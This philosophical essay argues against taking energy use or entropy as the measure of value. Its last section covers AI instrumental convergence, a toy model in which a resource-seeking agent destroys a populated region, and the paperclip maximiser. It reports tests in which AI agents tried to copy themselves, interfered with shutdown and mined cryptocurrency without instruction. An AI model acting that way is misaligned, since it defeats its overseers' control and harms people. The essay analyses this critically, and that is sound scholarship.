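Kiefer also suggests that entropy is the source of value. He appeals to Moore's open question, reasoning that entropy measures what a description of the facts leaves open. This seems to confuse two kinds of openness. A description of a shuffled pack of cards may leave open which card is on top, and we can settle that by turning the card over, but Moore's question would remain open even if we knew the position of every card.

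Kiefer admits that on his account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, and that agreeing about particular values takes much more, including a similar culture. He doesn't consider this a refutation, but it means his theory is at most about which things can have values, not which values they should have. He also doesn't recommend using more energy.

### What an organism's own standard requires

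Suppose sugar is good for a bacterium. By its own standard, an organism still needs only enough energy, and beyond some point more is useless or harmful. Most bacteria can't grow in jam because the sugar draws the water out of them, and a person with untreated diabetes can die with far too much sugar in her blood. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within limits, not pushing one of them as high as possible. A squirrel has good reason to store nuts for the winter, but if it did nothing else, it would never mate or notice a hawk.

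Meeting the standard may also be disastrous. Many tumours take up so much sugar that doctors can find them by injecting a radioactive form of it and seeing where it collects. Cells from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951 are still multiplying in laboratories, so they are very good at keeping themselves going. A drug that starves a tumour is bad for the tumour, but that gives an oncologist no reason to hesitate before prescribing it. A defender could reply that a tumour is only a malfunctioning part of the patient. That is true by the patient's standard, but the cells have their own, and we have to think that the patient matters more in order to prefer the patient's.

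Something that is good for a living thing is therefore not necessarily good overall. Eating a rabbit is good for a fox, but the fox's hunger gives the rabbit no reason to let itself be caught. Patients on ventilators need electricity to stay alive, which gives them a reason to want it. Their need gives the rest of the town a reason to supply it only if the patients matter to the town, or ought to. The doctor and philosopher Albert Schweitzer thought that every living thing's will to live deserves reverence. He may have been right, but this is a moral premise about other lives, and it doesn't favour those that use the most energy.

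People can even reject the standard for themselves. A hunger striker refuses food for the sake of a cause while her body still makes her hungry and breaks down fat for energy, so being alive has evidently not committed her to valuing energy above everything else.

### Why be an agent?

Perhaps the commitment comes from being able to act for reasons. *Constitutivists* try to derive reasons from what it is to be an agent, much as the standards for a good chess move follow from what chess is. Christine Korsgaard holds that in acting we make ourselves into unified agents, and that we can't do this without following moral principles. David Velleman holds that when we act, we aim to make sense to ourselves. He observes that a man who forgets why he is walking down a street will usually stop. If either is right, anyone who acts is committed to the resulting standard.

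Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, replied that we can still ask why we should be agents. The rules of chess determine the best move, but a player should leave the board if the building is about to collapse. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim is essential to agency and doesn't mind lacking it. Unless the shmagent has a reason to become an agent, the standards of agency seem to have no authority over him.

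Some constitutivists answer that we can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents, since even choosing not to act is an action. Silverstein (2015) defends constitutivism but rejects this reply in *The Shmagency Question*. He argues that we stop being agents whenever we fall asleep, and that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade stops being one permanently.

In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), Enoch argued that "Why should I be an agent?" seems to make sense without assuming any particular aim. Silverstein finds the question ambiguous and thinks the answer depends on who is asking. An agent who wonders whether to remain one is already reasoning about what to do, so the standards of agency apply to her, even if they imply that she should stop being one. Something that isn't an agent can't act for reasons, so he thinks asking what reasons it has makes no more sense than asking what reasons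 a squirrel has. But his solution depends on the view that only creatures that can reason have reasons, which Enoch doesn't have to accept.

In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This is plausible, since a father has duties to his child even if he never had a duty to become a father. But Kieran Setiya has pressed another objection to constitutivism, that the aim all agents share may not be specific enough to tell them what to do. If that aim is to make sense to oneself, for example, both sadists and saints can achieve it.

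To use this strategy, an energy theorist would have to show that capturing energy is the *aim* of action, not just something that action requires. Chess players need oxygen, for example, but their aim is checkmate. The best attempt might borrow from Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that anyone with any purpose must value what all purposes require. All purposes do require some energy, but only as a means, and writing a poem takes very little.

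The energy theorist can't use Silverstein's defence either. Silverstein could say that questions about reasons make sense only to agents, but they also make sense to agents who don't aim to keep themselves going. A patient deciding whether to have another round of chemotherapy can sensibly ask whether to go on living. She may think about her pain, her children and what she still hopes to do, and her body's need for free energy doesn't settle the question.

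## What would the energy standards require, and do they track how well lives go?

A patient can't use her need for energy to decide whether to go on living, but a country's energy use might still be a good guide to how well its people live. Researchers have tested this by comparing countries' energy use per head with their life expectancy, infant mortality or reported happiness. The results also matter for the bolder claims that make using more energy the test of right action, because such a test, unlike a proxy, can't have exceptions.

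### A curve that flattens

*Understanding the role of energy consumption in human development* (Martínez and Ebenhack, 2008) compared energy use in 120 countries with the United Nations' human development index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Among the poorest countries, a little more energy use went with a large rise in the index. The rise was moderate for countries in the middle and essentially zero for the heaviest users. Big energy exporters, such as OPEC members and some former Soviet states, followed a separate curve.

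Jackson, Ahlström and colleagues (2022), in *Human well-being and per capita energy use*, looked for the amount of energy use beyond which well-being improves little. They examined how well the best-performing countries did at each level of energy use, on nine measures of health, prosperity and the environment. Eight of the measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality and happiness, improved steeply and then levelled off somewhere between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person per year. Air quality kept improving up to 125 gigajoules. Using 75 gigajoules a year is like burning about six litres of petrol a day. According to Stanford University's *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022), the data covered 140 countries from 1971 to 2018, and the average American used 284 gigajoules a year, equivalent to about 24 litres of petrol a day.

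Jackson and his colleagues calculated that the world's average energy use, 79 gigajoules per person, could in principle give everyone at least 95 per cent of the best performance on every measure, if people shared it equally and nothing else held them back. The second condition is demanding because their method is based on what the most successful countries have managed with a given amount of energy. A country with bad hospitals won't match them just by reaching 79 gigajoules.

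Countries that use similar amounts of energy can have very different life expectancies. Economics from the Top Down's *Living the Good Life … Without Killing the Planet* (2020) calculates how far each country's life expectancy is from what the worldwide trend predicts for its energy use. Nigerians live 12 years less than predicted, and Costa Ricans about 10 years more.

Happiness follows energy use even more loosely. According to Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use lead to greater life satisfaction?*, among countries whose people rate their lives above 7 on a standard scale, energy use ranges from 47 gigajoules per person in Costa Rica to 672 in Iceland. Studies disagree about whether there is any link. Okulicz-Kozaryn and Altman, in *The Happiness-Energy Paradox*, report that energy use is unrelated to how people feel about their lives. *Household energy-saving behavior, its consumption,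 and life satisfaction in 37 countries* compares households instead of countries, and finds that those spending more on energy were more satisfied in 27 of the 37. The association between energy use and satisfaction was over three times as strong outside high-income countries as inside them, which fits the flattening curve.

### Does the curve ever go flat?

The political scientist Roger Pielke published a graph in which life expectancy seems to climb steadily with energy use, with no sign of levelling off. *Energy Consumption, Energy Distribution, and Clean Energy Use Together Affect Life Expectancy* (Weitensfelder, Moshammer and Ataniyazova, 2024) notes that the graph's energy axis is logarithmic, so each doubling of energy use takes up the same distance. If every doubling added five years of life, the graph would be a straight line, even though going from 160 to 320 gigajoules would take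 eight times as much extra energy as going from 20 to 40 for the same five years.

Weitensfelder and her colleagues then tried a different model, in which life expectancy rises in a straight line with energy use up to a threshold and stays constant after that. They fitted it to World Bank data for each year up to 2014 and found a clear threshold every year, though it moved, rising after 2000. In *Across a Moving Threshold*, Steinberger and Roberts (2009) had already criticized most earlier studies for assuming that the link between energy and living standards doesn't change over time.

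Because the model makes life expectancy flat above the threshold, it can't rule out small further gains. At the top, a curve that rises more and more slowly looks much like one that stops rising. The difference hardly matters for most policies, since on either curve the next gigajoule does far more good in Niger than in Canada. It matters more for the claim that using more energy always makes lives better, because only the curve that keeps rising is consistent with that claim.

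### Power stations and vaccines

People in rich countries may live longer because they use more energy, or because they are rich, which lets them both use more energy and afford doctors. Weitensfelder and her colleagues could not separate these explanations because energy use and income per head were too closely correlated in their data to include in the same model. They accept that comparing whole countries can never establish a cause.

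In *Your money or your life?*, Steinberger, Lamb and Sakai (2020) followed 70 countries from 1971 to 2014. A made-up example shows their method. Suppose that in 1971 life expectancy was typically 50 years plus a fifth of a year for each gigajoule of energy a country used per person, and that by 2014 the 50 had risen to 60 while the fifth stayed the same. If average use rose from 40 to 60 gigajoules per person, life expectancy rose from 58 to 72 years. The extra energy accounts for 4 of the 14 added years. The other 10 came from changes that helped countries at every level of energy use, as vaccines and clean water might.

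The real gain was also almost 14 years, and growth in total energy use accounted for only 26 per cent of it. Growth in home electricity accounted for 60 per cent and growth in the food supply for 45 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because Steinberger and her colleagues tested each factor separately, and the factors overlap. Still, this suggests that what people do with energy matters more than how much their country uses. Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use increase life expectancy?* reports that dozens of countries in Africa, Asia and South America also made notable gains since 1980 with very modest increases in energy use.

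Steinberger and her colleagues go too far when they conclude that fossil fuels have not contributed significantly to human development. Much of the electricity they credit with longer lives came from burning coal and gas. A poor country may also gain ten years of life expectancy from vaccines while using little energy itself, because laboratories and factories elsewhere used a lot of energy to develop and make them.

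### How much is enough?

Some researchers calculate an energy threshold rather than reading one off a graph. They list what a decent life requires, such as a warm room, clean water, a refrigerator, a clinic and transport to work, and add up the energy needed to provide it. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) cites a 1985 estimate of 33 gigajoules per person per year, or a steady supply of about one kilowatt. According to *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland and the space for affluence*, more recent estimates range from about 10 to 30 gigajoules, well below the current world average. Yet most people still lack several of the things on such lists, most often transport, cooling and sanitation.

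These figures are for energy delivered to users, while Jackson and his colleagues counted energy at the source, so the two are not directly comparable. Carbon Brief's *Fossil fuel use not closely linked to longer life expectancy, study suggests* quotes an estimate that household electricity contains only about a third of the energy in the fuel used to generate it, because the average fossil-fuelled power station wastes the rest.

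Reaching the minimum does not guarantee a decent life, since somebody else may be using the energy. P2P Foundation's *Satisfying Human Needs at Low Energy Use* reports a study's finding that countries with better public services satisfy more of their people's needs with less energy. Anyone listing needs also has to consider people before energy. A wheelchair user may need a lift that her neighbour can do without, and nobody could learn this from the lift's electricity consumption.

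### The case for much more energy

Some people think talk of thresholds is far too cautious. *Synthetic biology for sustainable abundance* points to the clear connection between energy, income and quality of life, and asks whether the reader would rather live in one of the big rich democracies or in Afghanistan, Somalia or South Sudan. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall partly blames the levelling off of American energy use for disappointing technological progress since the 1970s. On this view, the curve flattens because we have run out of good uses for energy at today's prices. If energy were ten times cheaper, dry countries could turn seawater into drinking water and farmers could grow vegetables indoors all year.

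Alan Barreca and colleagues found in 2016 that very hot days had become about 75 per cent less deadly in the United States since 1960, and that home air conditioning explained nearly all of the improvement. An estimate made in 1950 of the energy needed for a decent life might well have left out air conditioning. National energy figures can also make rich countries look more frugal than they are, because the energy used to make an imported car usually counts towards the exporter's total.

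This is a strong case for cheap, plentiful energy, especially in hot, poor countries, but it doesn't show that energy use is always worthwhile. The same article concedes that nobody can say whether Americans live better than the Japanese, who use half as much energy per head, or the British, who use 37 per cent as much. And people who call for more energy want it for drinking water and survivable summers.

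Ivan Illich, a social critic of the 1970s, argued the opposite. *Energy Constraints* (Mitcham and Rolston, 2013) describes his view that energy helps people only up to a threshold, beyond which experts and institutions take control of their lives. Illich put the limit for transport at about 15 miles an hour, above which a traveller increasingly becomes a passive consumer of travel. Faster travel can clearly benefit people, as it does for patients in an ambulance, but he was right that a faster and more powerful society can leave its members with less say over how they live.

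### Equal energy, unequal lives

An energy standard could avoid all these exceptions if we measured quality of life by energy use. Mitcham and Rolston note that some arguments for energy growth come close to doing this, and they rightly call it circular. To be more than a definition, the standard has to give believable results when energy use doesn't match how well people live.

Suppose a town and a prison camp each use 50 megawatts. The town uses the power for homes, schools and a hospital, while the camp uses it for fences, searchlights and workshops where inmates labour until they collapse. The energy-maximising standard ranks them equally, and would rank the camp higher if it ran one more searchlight. The waste-minimising standard would rank the camp higher if its motors lost less heat. A defender could add that when two options use the same energy, we should choose the one with less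 suffering, but this would protect hardly anyone because two options almost never use exactly the same amount.

Suppose a thousand islanders have 79,000 gigajoules a year between them. They could take 79 each, which is the world average, or one man could use nearly all of it to heat a private lake while the others went cold. The total is the same either way, so the standard gives no reason to prefer equal shares, much as Posner's theory gave no reason to care who ended up with the money. A defender can reply that the curve flattens, so ten gigajoules would transform a cold family's life and make almost no difference to the man with the lake. That is an excellent reason to share the energy, but it depends on how well the islanders live rather than on how much energy they have in total.

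A man with three weeks to live needs a nurse every day to give him morphine and change his dressings. He will never work again. Under the waste-minimising standard, all of his care is waste unless his comfort counts as a use. The energy-maximising standard assigns some value to the 300 watts his oxygen machine draws, but it would assign more to a fan heater in an empty garage, because the heater draws more power. It also counts against the nurse's work, because the nurse could spend those three weeks installing solar panels.

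In an online discussion, a critic put a harsher case to Tyler, who believes that living things tend to maximise entropy production. In it, aliens offer to blow up a distant star if he tortures fifty children to death for the aliens' amusement. Tyler answered that explosions are usually a bad way to maximise entropy, because they destroy living things, which would have produced more in the long run. The critic replied that the star was too far away for its explosion to harm anyone, and stipulated that the explosion would produce more entropy than the children ever could. Elsewhere in the exchange, Tyler said he was describing how ecosystems behave, not making a moral claim, so the example doesn't count against him.

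The star example counts against anyone who makes energy the measure of right and wrong, but it needs a change to test the energy-maximising standard, because nobody captures the energy an exploding star releases. Suppose aliens offered instead to surround the star with solar collectors and use the power to heat empty rooms. A star like the sun would supply about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so by this standard refusing the offer would be one of the worst acts in history.

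### Does kindness pay?

Defenders can reply that cruelty is bad for energy use in the long run. Ostwald argued that unfair treatment wastes energy by provoking resistance. Defenders could add that people who trust one another spend less on guards and locks, and that scientists who aren't afraid of the police are more likely to report an unsafe reactor. When a country looks after its dying, everyone else has less to fear and can get on with their work. Perhaps a society that tortured children for energy would soon be too frightened and divided to build anything.

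There is some truth in this, and it gives a government with no interest in kindness a reason to behave better. But it is doubtful as a general rule. Weitensfelder and her colleagues report that the heaviest energy users per head in 2014 were Iceland and the countries around the Persian Gulf. Iceland is a democracy with strong worker protections, while several Gulf states are monarchies that depend on migrant labourers with few rights.

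Even if kindness usually saved energy, the defence would condemn cruelty only when it wasted energy. A woman with advanced dementia, like an orphan whose guardian secretly cheats her, can't resist a care worker who torments her. If she has no visitors and forgets the abuse by evening, it doesn't damage anyone's trust either, so the defence gives the worker no reason to stop.

The energy needed for cruelty also changes with technology. A slaveholder in 1840 had to feed overseers and pay men to hunt for runaways. With cameras and electronic tags, one guard could watch hundreds of captives, which would take far less energy. If slavery were wrong because of what it wastes, these inventions would make it less wrong, but most of us think they would only make it more dangerous.

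A more careful defender might say that we should judge rules instead of single acts. People are bad at predicting when cruelty will go unnoticed, and if everyone made exceptions whenever they saw an advantage, there would soon be no rule left. So everyone, including the care worker, should follow the rule "never be cruel". Utilitarians often defend promises and rights in the same way, and this defense works fairly well for them.

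It works less well for an energy theory, because "never be cruel" is probably not the rule that captures the most energy. A rule against cruelty to anyone who can work, fight back or attract sympathy would keep nearly all the benefits of trust. It would leave out the woman with dementia, severely disabled orphans and most animals, whose care takes energy and returns little. Utilitarians have a reason to include them all, because they can all suffer. Energy theorists would have to hope that people can't follow the narrower rule without becoming cruel to everyone else, but many past societies treated their own members decently while being cruel to their slaves.

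### The pacemaker and the patio heater

Defenders of an energy standard could also count only energy that serves useful ends. Heating empty rooms and running the searchlights at the prison camp would then score nothing. This defence is close to what Ostwald had in mind, since his slogan was to use energy as well as to save it, but it depends on what "useful" means.

The motor on a prison camp's gate does useful work, in the engineer's sense, every time it locks the inmates in. To exclude that work, a defender of the energy standard has to define "useful" as "useful for good purposes", which no instrument can measure.

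Once the word has that meaning, the quantity of energy no longer matters very much. A heart pacemaker runs on roughly ten millionths of a watt. An electric patio heater uses about 2,000 watts, and it is useful too, since it keeps people warm outdoors. If we score each device by multiplying its power by its usefulness, the pacemaker scores higher only if we rate it more than about 200 million times as useful as the heater. We could do that, but we would be choosing the number to fit our prior judgment that saving a life matters more than keeping people warm on a patio.

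The defender might instead credit the pacemaker with all the energy its owner goes on to use. But then a frequent flyer would be a better candidate for a pacemaker than a woman who lives simply and grows her own vegetables, and cardiologists should not choose patients that way.

The defender also has to choose, as with the battery, between counting the energy that goes in and the energy that comes out. An LED lamp gives as much light from 8 watts as an incandescent bulb gives from 60, so counting the electricity used makes the incandescent bulb more than seven times as good. Counting the light makes more sense, and considering whether anyone is using it, for example to read, makes more sense still.

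Someone can still call the result an energy theory, because everything useful takes some energy, but that doesn't show that energy is the basis of morality. Everything useful also takes time, and we don't conclude that time is the basis of morality. Yet a theory on which the right act is the one that uses time most usefully would give exactly the same verdicts, provided that "useful" meant the same thing in both theories.

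### Are other theories any better?

Every theory that reduces morality to one thing has trouble with some cases. In 1957 H. J. McCloskey challenged utilitarianism with the case of a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man, and who would apparently cause more happiness by doing so. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much pleasure from everything it consumes that utilitarianism would require the rest of us to sacrifice ourselves to feed it. Derek Parfit pointed out that a large enough population whose lives were barely worth living would contain more happiness than a smaller one whose lives were excellent. Kant's followers have trouble with his claim that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding.

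A consistent utilitarian would refuse the aliens' offer, but would still have to torture one child if that were the only way to spare fifty others the same treatment. Many people find that monstrous, so it would be unfair to reject an energy theory merely because it too looks bad in some imaginary case.

The aliens' offer is worse than the other cases, though, because fifty children would die in agony to warm some empty rooms, which benefits no one. In the other cases, someone would benefit. Those who think the utilitarian is wrong can still see that she is trying to spare fifty children from agony. The sheriff would save people from a riot, and the utility monster enjoys its meals.

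An energy-maximiser may object that this comparison assumes the point in dispute, that warm empty rooms are worth nothing. That's fair, but he can't offer someone who disagrees an example as persuasive as a toothache. Most of us already accept that pain is bad, including other people's. This is why the utilitarian's hard cases are hard, since both the happiness at stake and the innocent man's rights matter to us.

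Utilitarianism also conflicts with people's rights mostly in rare or invented situations. Its demand that comfortable people give away much of their income applies every day, but few people think giving to the poor is wrong. An energy theory, by contrast, gives bad advice about ordinary choices, such as which light bulb to buy and whether to send a nurse to a dying man.

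## Why do AI alignment researchers treat resources as means and not as ends?

Many AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, expect advanced AI systems to seek energy and other resources even if nobody asks them to. The systems would seek resources for the sake of some further goal, which might be worthless, so these researchers don't take this behavior as a sign that resources are good in themselves.

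### Why a chess robot might gather electricity

Suppose a company builds a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. More computers would let it search further ahead, more electricity would run more computers, and money would buy both. If someone switched it off, it would win no more games. A robot that planned well enough would therefore have reasons to collect electricity and money and to stay switched on, even though its designers never told it to care about these things.

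In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called "drives", unless their designers counteracted them. The last on his list are drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. These closely resemble the energy-maximising and waste-minimising standards, but Omohundro derived them from the fact that resources are useful, without assuming that resources are good.

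Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the *instrumental convergence* thesis. Some things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes time, space, matter and free energy among them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, most people file their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other goals, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do so.

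The thesis is easy to overstate. A million pounds would help almost anyone achieve almost any goal, but few people rob banks, because most think robbery is wrong or not worth the risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that agents with different goals will seek power, but that the claim may not predict very much. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. For example, a preacher may gain more power from a printing press than from a warship, but an admiral would choose the warship.

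### A universe made of bits

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument mathematically, using a model of a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region, and its resources determine which actions are available. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is *indifferent* to a region if it would give that region the same score whatever happened there.

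A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that yields new resources and has no permanent cost. Building solar panels is roughly like this, because the panels eventually repay the energy it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about an agent that could have a cheap lunch in a region using only resources that it doesn't need elsewhere:

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best plans takes resources from there.
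2. If those resources would also let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, *every* best plan takes them.
3. The second result holds even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

In the proofs, extra resources add options and never remove any, so taking them can't lower the agent's score elsewhere. If taking them raises its total score, a plan that leaves them alone isn't the best one.

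Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves a useless X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent scores one point for each 1 in region A and is indifferent to region B, where people live:

| | Region A | Region B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
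| At the start | 0000 | 1010 | 0 |
| Best plan that leaves B alone | XX11 | 1010 | 2 |
| Best plan overall | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |

The agent destroys region B because it can burn the bits of the people there, not because it is hostile to them. If the agent also gave one point for leaving B untouched, the plan that spares B would score 3, and the agent would still destroy B. If it gave three points, the plan that spares B would score 5, and B would survive.

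However, the agent has to care about the right thing. If it gave one point for each 1 in region B, as it does in region A, it would burn or flip all the remaining 0s, and people whose lives depended on the pattern 1010 would still lose that pattern.

The second result does not hold if taking the resources uses up more than it yields, or if the agent has no use for them. If region A had started as 1111, the agent would have gained nothing by burning region B, but it would also have had no reason to spare that region.

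In this model, an agent with a use for more energy would take the Earth's supply as well as what is available elsewhere, unless stripping the Earth used up more resources than it yielded. Plentiful energy elsewhere is therefore not enough to protect people, though some writers expect powerful machines to leave us alone because of it. The agent would trade only while trading brought in more than taking what it wants by force, whereas the engineer J. Storrs Hall has argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to benefit from trade.

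Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. The model is also very idealised. Its agent stands outside the universe, knows the result of every action and always finds the best plan, while real systems rely on approximations. The model therefore can't be used to predict when a system with limited abilities would start to behave like this. It is mainly useful for showing which assumptions someone would have to deny to reject its conclusion. Designers could avoid building systems that maximise anything, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention research on AI systems with more limited aims.

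### What AI agents have done so far

Researchers can now run tests on language-model agents, which use a text-generating model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues reported cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself without being asked. In other tests that year, some models interfered with a shutdown to finish their work.

In the clearest case of an agent taking resources, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported around the start of 2026 that an agent they were training had used their processors to mine cryptocurrency, although its instructions didn't mention mining. In 2026, other researchers gave agents more ordinary work in which they could gain something by taking resources or protecting themselves. The agents seldom did either, but small changes to their instructions or tools could make a large difference.

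This is some evidence for instrumental convergence, but it is hard to interpret. Many of the scenarios were artificial, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A model may copy itself because it learned from stories in which computers do that, or ignore a shutdown because its training rewarded finishing tasks whatever the consequences. Most of the tests measured self-preservation, deception or obedience rather than how much energy or computing power an agent tried to obtain. Agents that rarely seek extra resources today might do so more often once they can plan further ahead.

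None of these findings is evidence about whether resources are good. The Alibaba researchers treated the mining as a security problem, and they would have had no reason to view it more favorably if every agent they trained had done it.

### Clever machines with pointless goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an intelligent system need not put the resources it gathers to good use. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use that skill to calculate the digits of pi or count the grains of sand on a beach. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human values.

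In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would be useless to anyone. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use.

Armstrong then considers what denying this narrower thesis would imply. If no highly capable agent could have the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, then a society with a million years, enormous resources and every incentive to design such an agent would have to fail. The society couldn't even pursue the goal itself, however much it wanted to. That is very hard to believe, since people have organised themselves efficiently for purposes at least as strange. Armstrong concludes that a machine's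 intelligence would be little guarantee against a goal like this, though he doesn't claim to have proved that we could build a machine with that goal.

The paperclip maximiser is the standard example of such an agent. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) traces it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. A company builds an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and the AI becomes far more intelligent than any human. People contain atoms it could use, and they might try to switch it off, so it turns them into paperclips along with everything else it can reach.

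Such a machine would do extremely well by the measures of energy use discussed so far. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors and used all the power, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, it would score 2.1 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, compared with humanity's 0.73. It would also waste little energy, because every joule wasted would mean fewer paperclips. But nobody would be left to use the paperclips or enjoy anything else.

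A machine that calculated the digits of pi would never finish, and it could keep using the sun's power for as long as the sun shone. This example avoids an objection an energy-maximiser could make to the paperclip machine, which is that finished paperclips use no energy, so the machine would eventually stop meeting the standard. An energy-maximiser who disapproves of the pi machine must care about something besides the amount of energy it uses.

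### Roko's universal instrumental values

In 2008 a blogger called Roko, then a mathematics student at Cambridge, proposed that we should adopt as final values whatever a large majority of agents would pursue as means, including resources. He called these "universal instrumental values" and gave "creativity" as one example. Roko knew of Frankena's long list of final values, but he thought his own were more objective because they didn't depend on the tastes of one species.

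Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who helped to found the field of AI alignment, replied in his August 2008 essay *Invisible Frameworks*. He began by observing that there is no action every possible mind would take. A mind could have the single goal of not pressing a certain button, however useful pressing it might be. At most, there are buttons that most minds would press, such as one that supplied free energy, but "most" depends on how we count possible minds.

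Yudkowsky's second objection was that Roko's rule makes us lose sight of our purposes. Nearly every agent finds travel useful, so by this rule travel should be a final value, and we should drive around with no destination. Roko presumably didn't want this conclusion. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had considered only means that people already admire, like creativity, and had felt no need to test his rule on others.

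Readers of the essay added worse examples. One pointed out that most agents would find it useful to destroy any agent with different goals, so Roko's rule seemed to recommend that too. Another replied that agents usually have more productive things to do than fight one another. This is often true, but it seems like the wrong reason to object to killing one's rivals.

A critic named Carl had already raised a different problem on Roko's blog. If one agent wants to maximize pleasure in the world and another wants to maximize suffering, each wants resources for itself and would rather the other had none. Roko answered that he was considering each agent in isolation. But if we consider them together, their shared desire for resources puts them in conflict rather than giving them a common goal.

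Yudkowsky's deepest objection was to Roko's claim that his values were objective. "How many agents would do this?" may have a single correct answer whoever asks it, once we have settled how to count agents, but so does "How healthy are the people in this town?", once we have defined health. If having a definite answer makes a value objective, then health is an objective value too. If an objective value has to compel every mind, Roko's values aren't objective, because a paperclip maximiser wouldn't change its goal on learning that most agents like to travel.

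To explain why Roko hadn't noticed this, Yudkowsky used an imaginary people called the Pebblesorters, who think it is right to make heaps containing a prime number of pebbles. If someone tells them that 91 is 13 times 7, they stop making heaps of 91. An outsider immediately wonders why anyone should care whether a heap is prime. Roko could have asked the same question about his standard, but he assumed that a widely shared goal was better. Favoring widely shared goals is a preference like any other, and Yudkowsky saw no reason it should overrule our preferences for health and happiness.

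Roko at first replied that Yudkowsky was setting an impossible test for objective morality. Anyone can write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything, so no moral theory could convince every possible mind. This is a good reason to reject that test, but Roko still had to explain why we should value what most agents find useful.

After long thought, Roko wrote that the criticism was "largely correct". He accepted that finding universality compelling is itself a preference about values, which someone could reject. He still thought it might be possible to pick out some values as special, but doubted that anybody should care. He said he had never wanted to give an AI these values. He had been trying to state precisely a common theme in transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. He called this theme "techno-worship" and accepted that Yudkowsky's objections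 applied to it as well.

They apply just as well to the energy-maximising standard. One reader of the exchange said that universal instrumental values, Omohundro's drives and "god's utility function" (Tyler's name for the tendency to produce entropy) all seemed to be the same idea.

### Counting the chocolate twice

Yudkowsky also accused Roko of counting the same value twice. Suppose you want some chocolate, which is worth 10 points to you. If you drive to the shop, you have a 50 per cent chance of getting it, so the trip is worth 5 points as a means. Walking to a nearer shop gives you a 40 per cent chance and is worth 4. You now decide, following Roko, that because driving is so useful it should also have a final value of 5:

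| | Chance of chocolate | Value as a means | Total if driving has a final value of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the shop | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Walk to the nearer shop | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| Drive around aimlessly | 0% | 0 | 5 |

An aimless drive now ranks above a walk that might well have got you some chocolate. The trip to the shop scores 10, as much as having the chocolate for certain, because you have counted the same 50 per cent chance twice.

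A smaller bonus does less harm but can still lead to the wrong choice. If driving had a final value of 1 and the further shop had only a 35 per cent chance of stocking chocolate, driving there would score 3.5 + 1, or 4.5, so you would drive even though walking gave you a better chance of getting chocolate.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes someone who is about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's supply. He puts down his car keys. The value of the trip depended on a belief about the chocolate, so it disappeared when the belief changed. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as a planning shortcut that saves us from working out every consequence each time, but that we should stop using when a means no longer leads to what we want. For example, getting into the car is normally a useful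 step towards the supermarket, but nobody would do it by tearing off the door with a steam shovel.

Adding up the value of means can also inflate a total, even when nobody confuses them with ends. *Terminal vs Instrumental* warns that adding up all the instrumental values in a chain of events may count some value more than once. For example, gas, electricity and a ventilator may each be necessary to keep one patient alive. If we counted each as worth a life and then added the patient's own life, we would get a total of four lives when only one person's life is at stake.

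Someone can reasonably enjoy driving for its own sake, because the pleasure of the drive is separate from anything she might buy on the way. But it is a mistake to give driving final value *because* it leads to chocolate. Similarly, pointing to hospitals, heating and light doesn't show that energy is good for its own sake, since we have already counted the good that those things do.

### Land's case against orthogonality

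The British philosopher Nick Land, whose writing about technology and capitalism influenced the accelerationists, rejects the separation between intelligence and goals. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his essay "Against Orthogonality", where he argues that even his opponents recognise some values, Omohundro's drives, as belonging to advanced intelligence itself. If every advanced intelligence seeks to preserve and improve itself, those aims are not arbitrary in the way that the goal of making paperclips is. Land also claims that every final goal found in nature began as a useful means that outgrew its original purpose.

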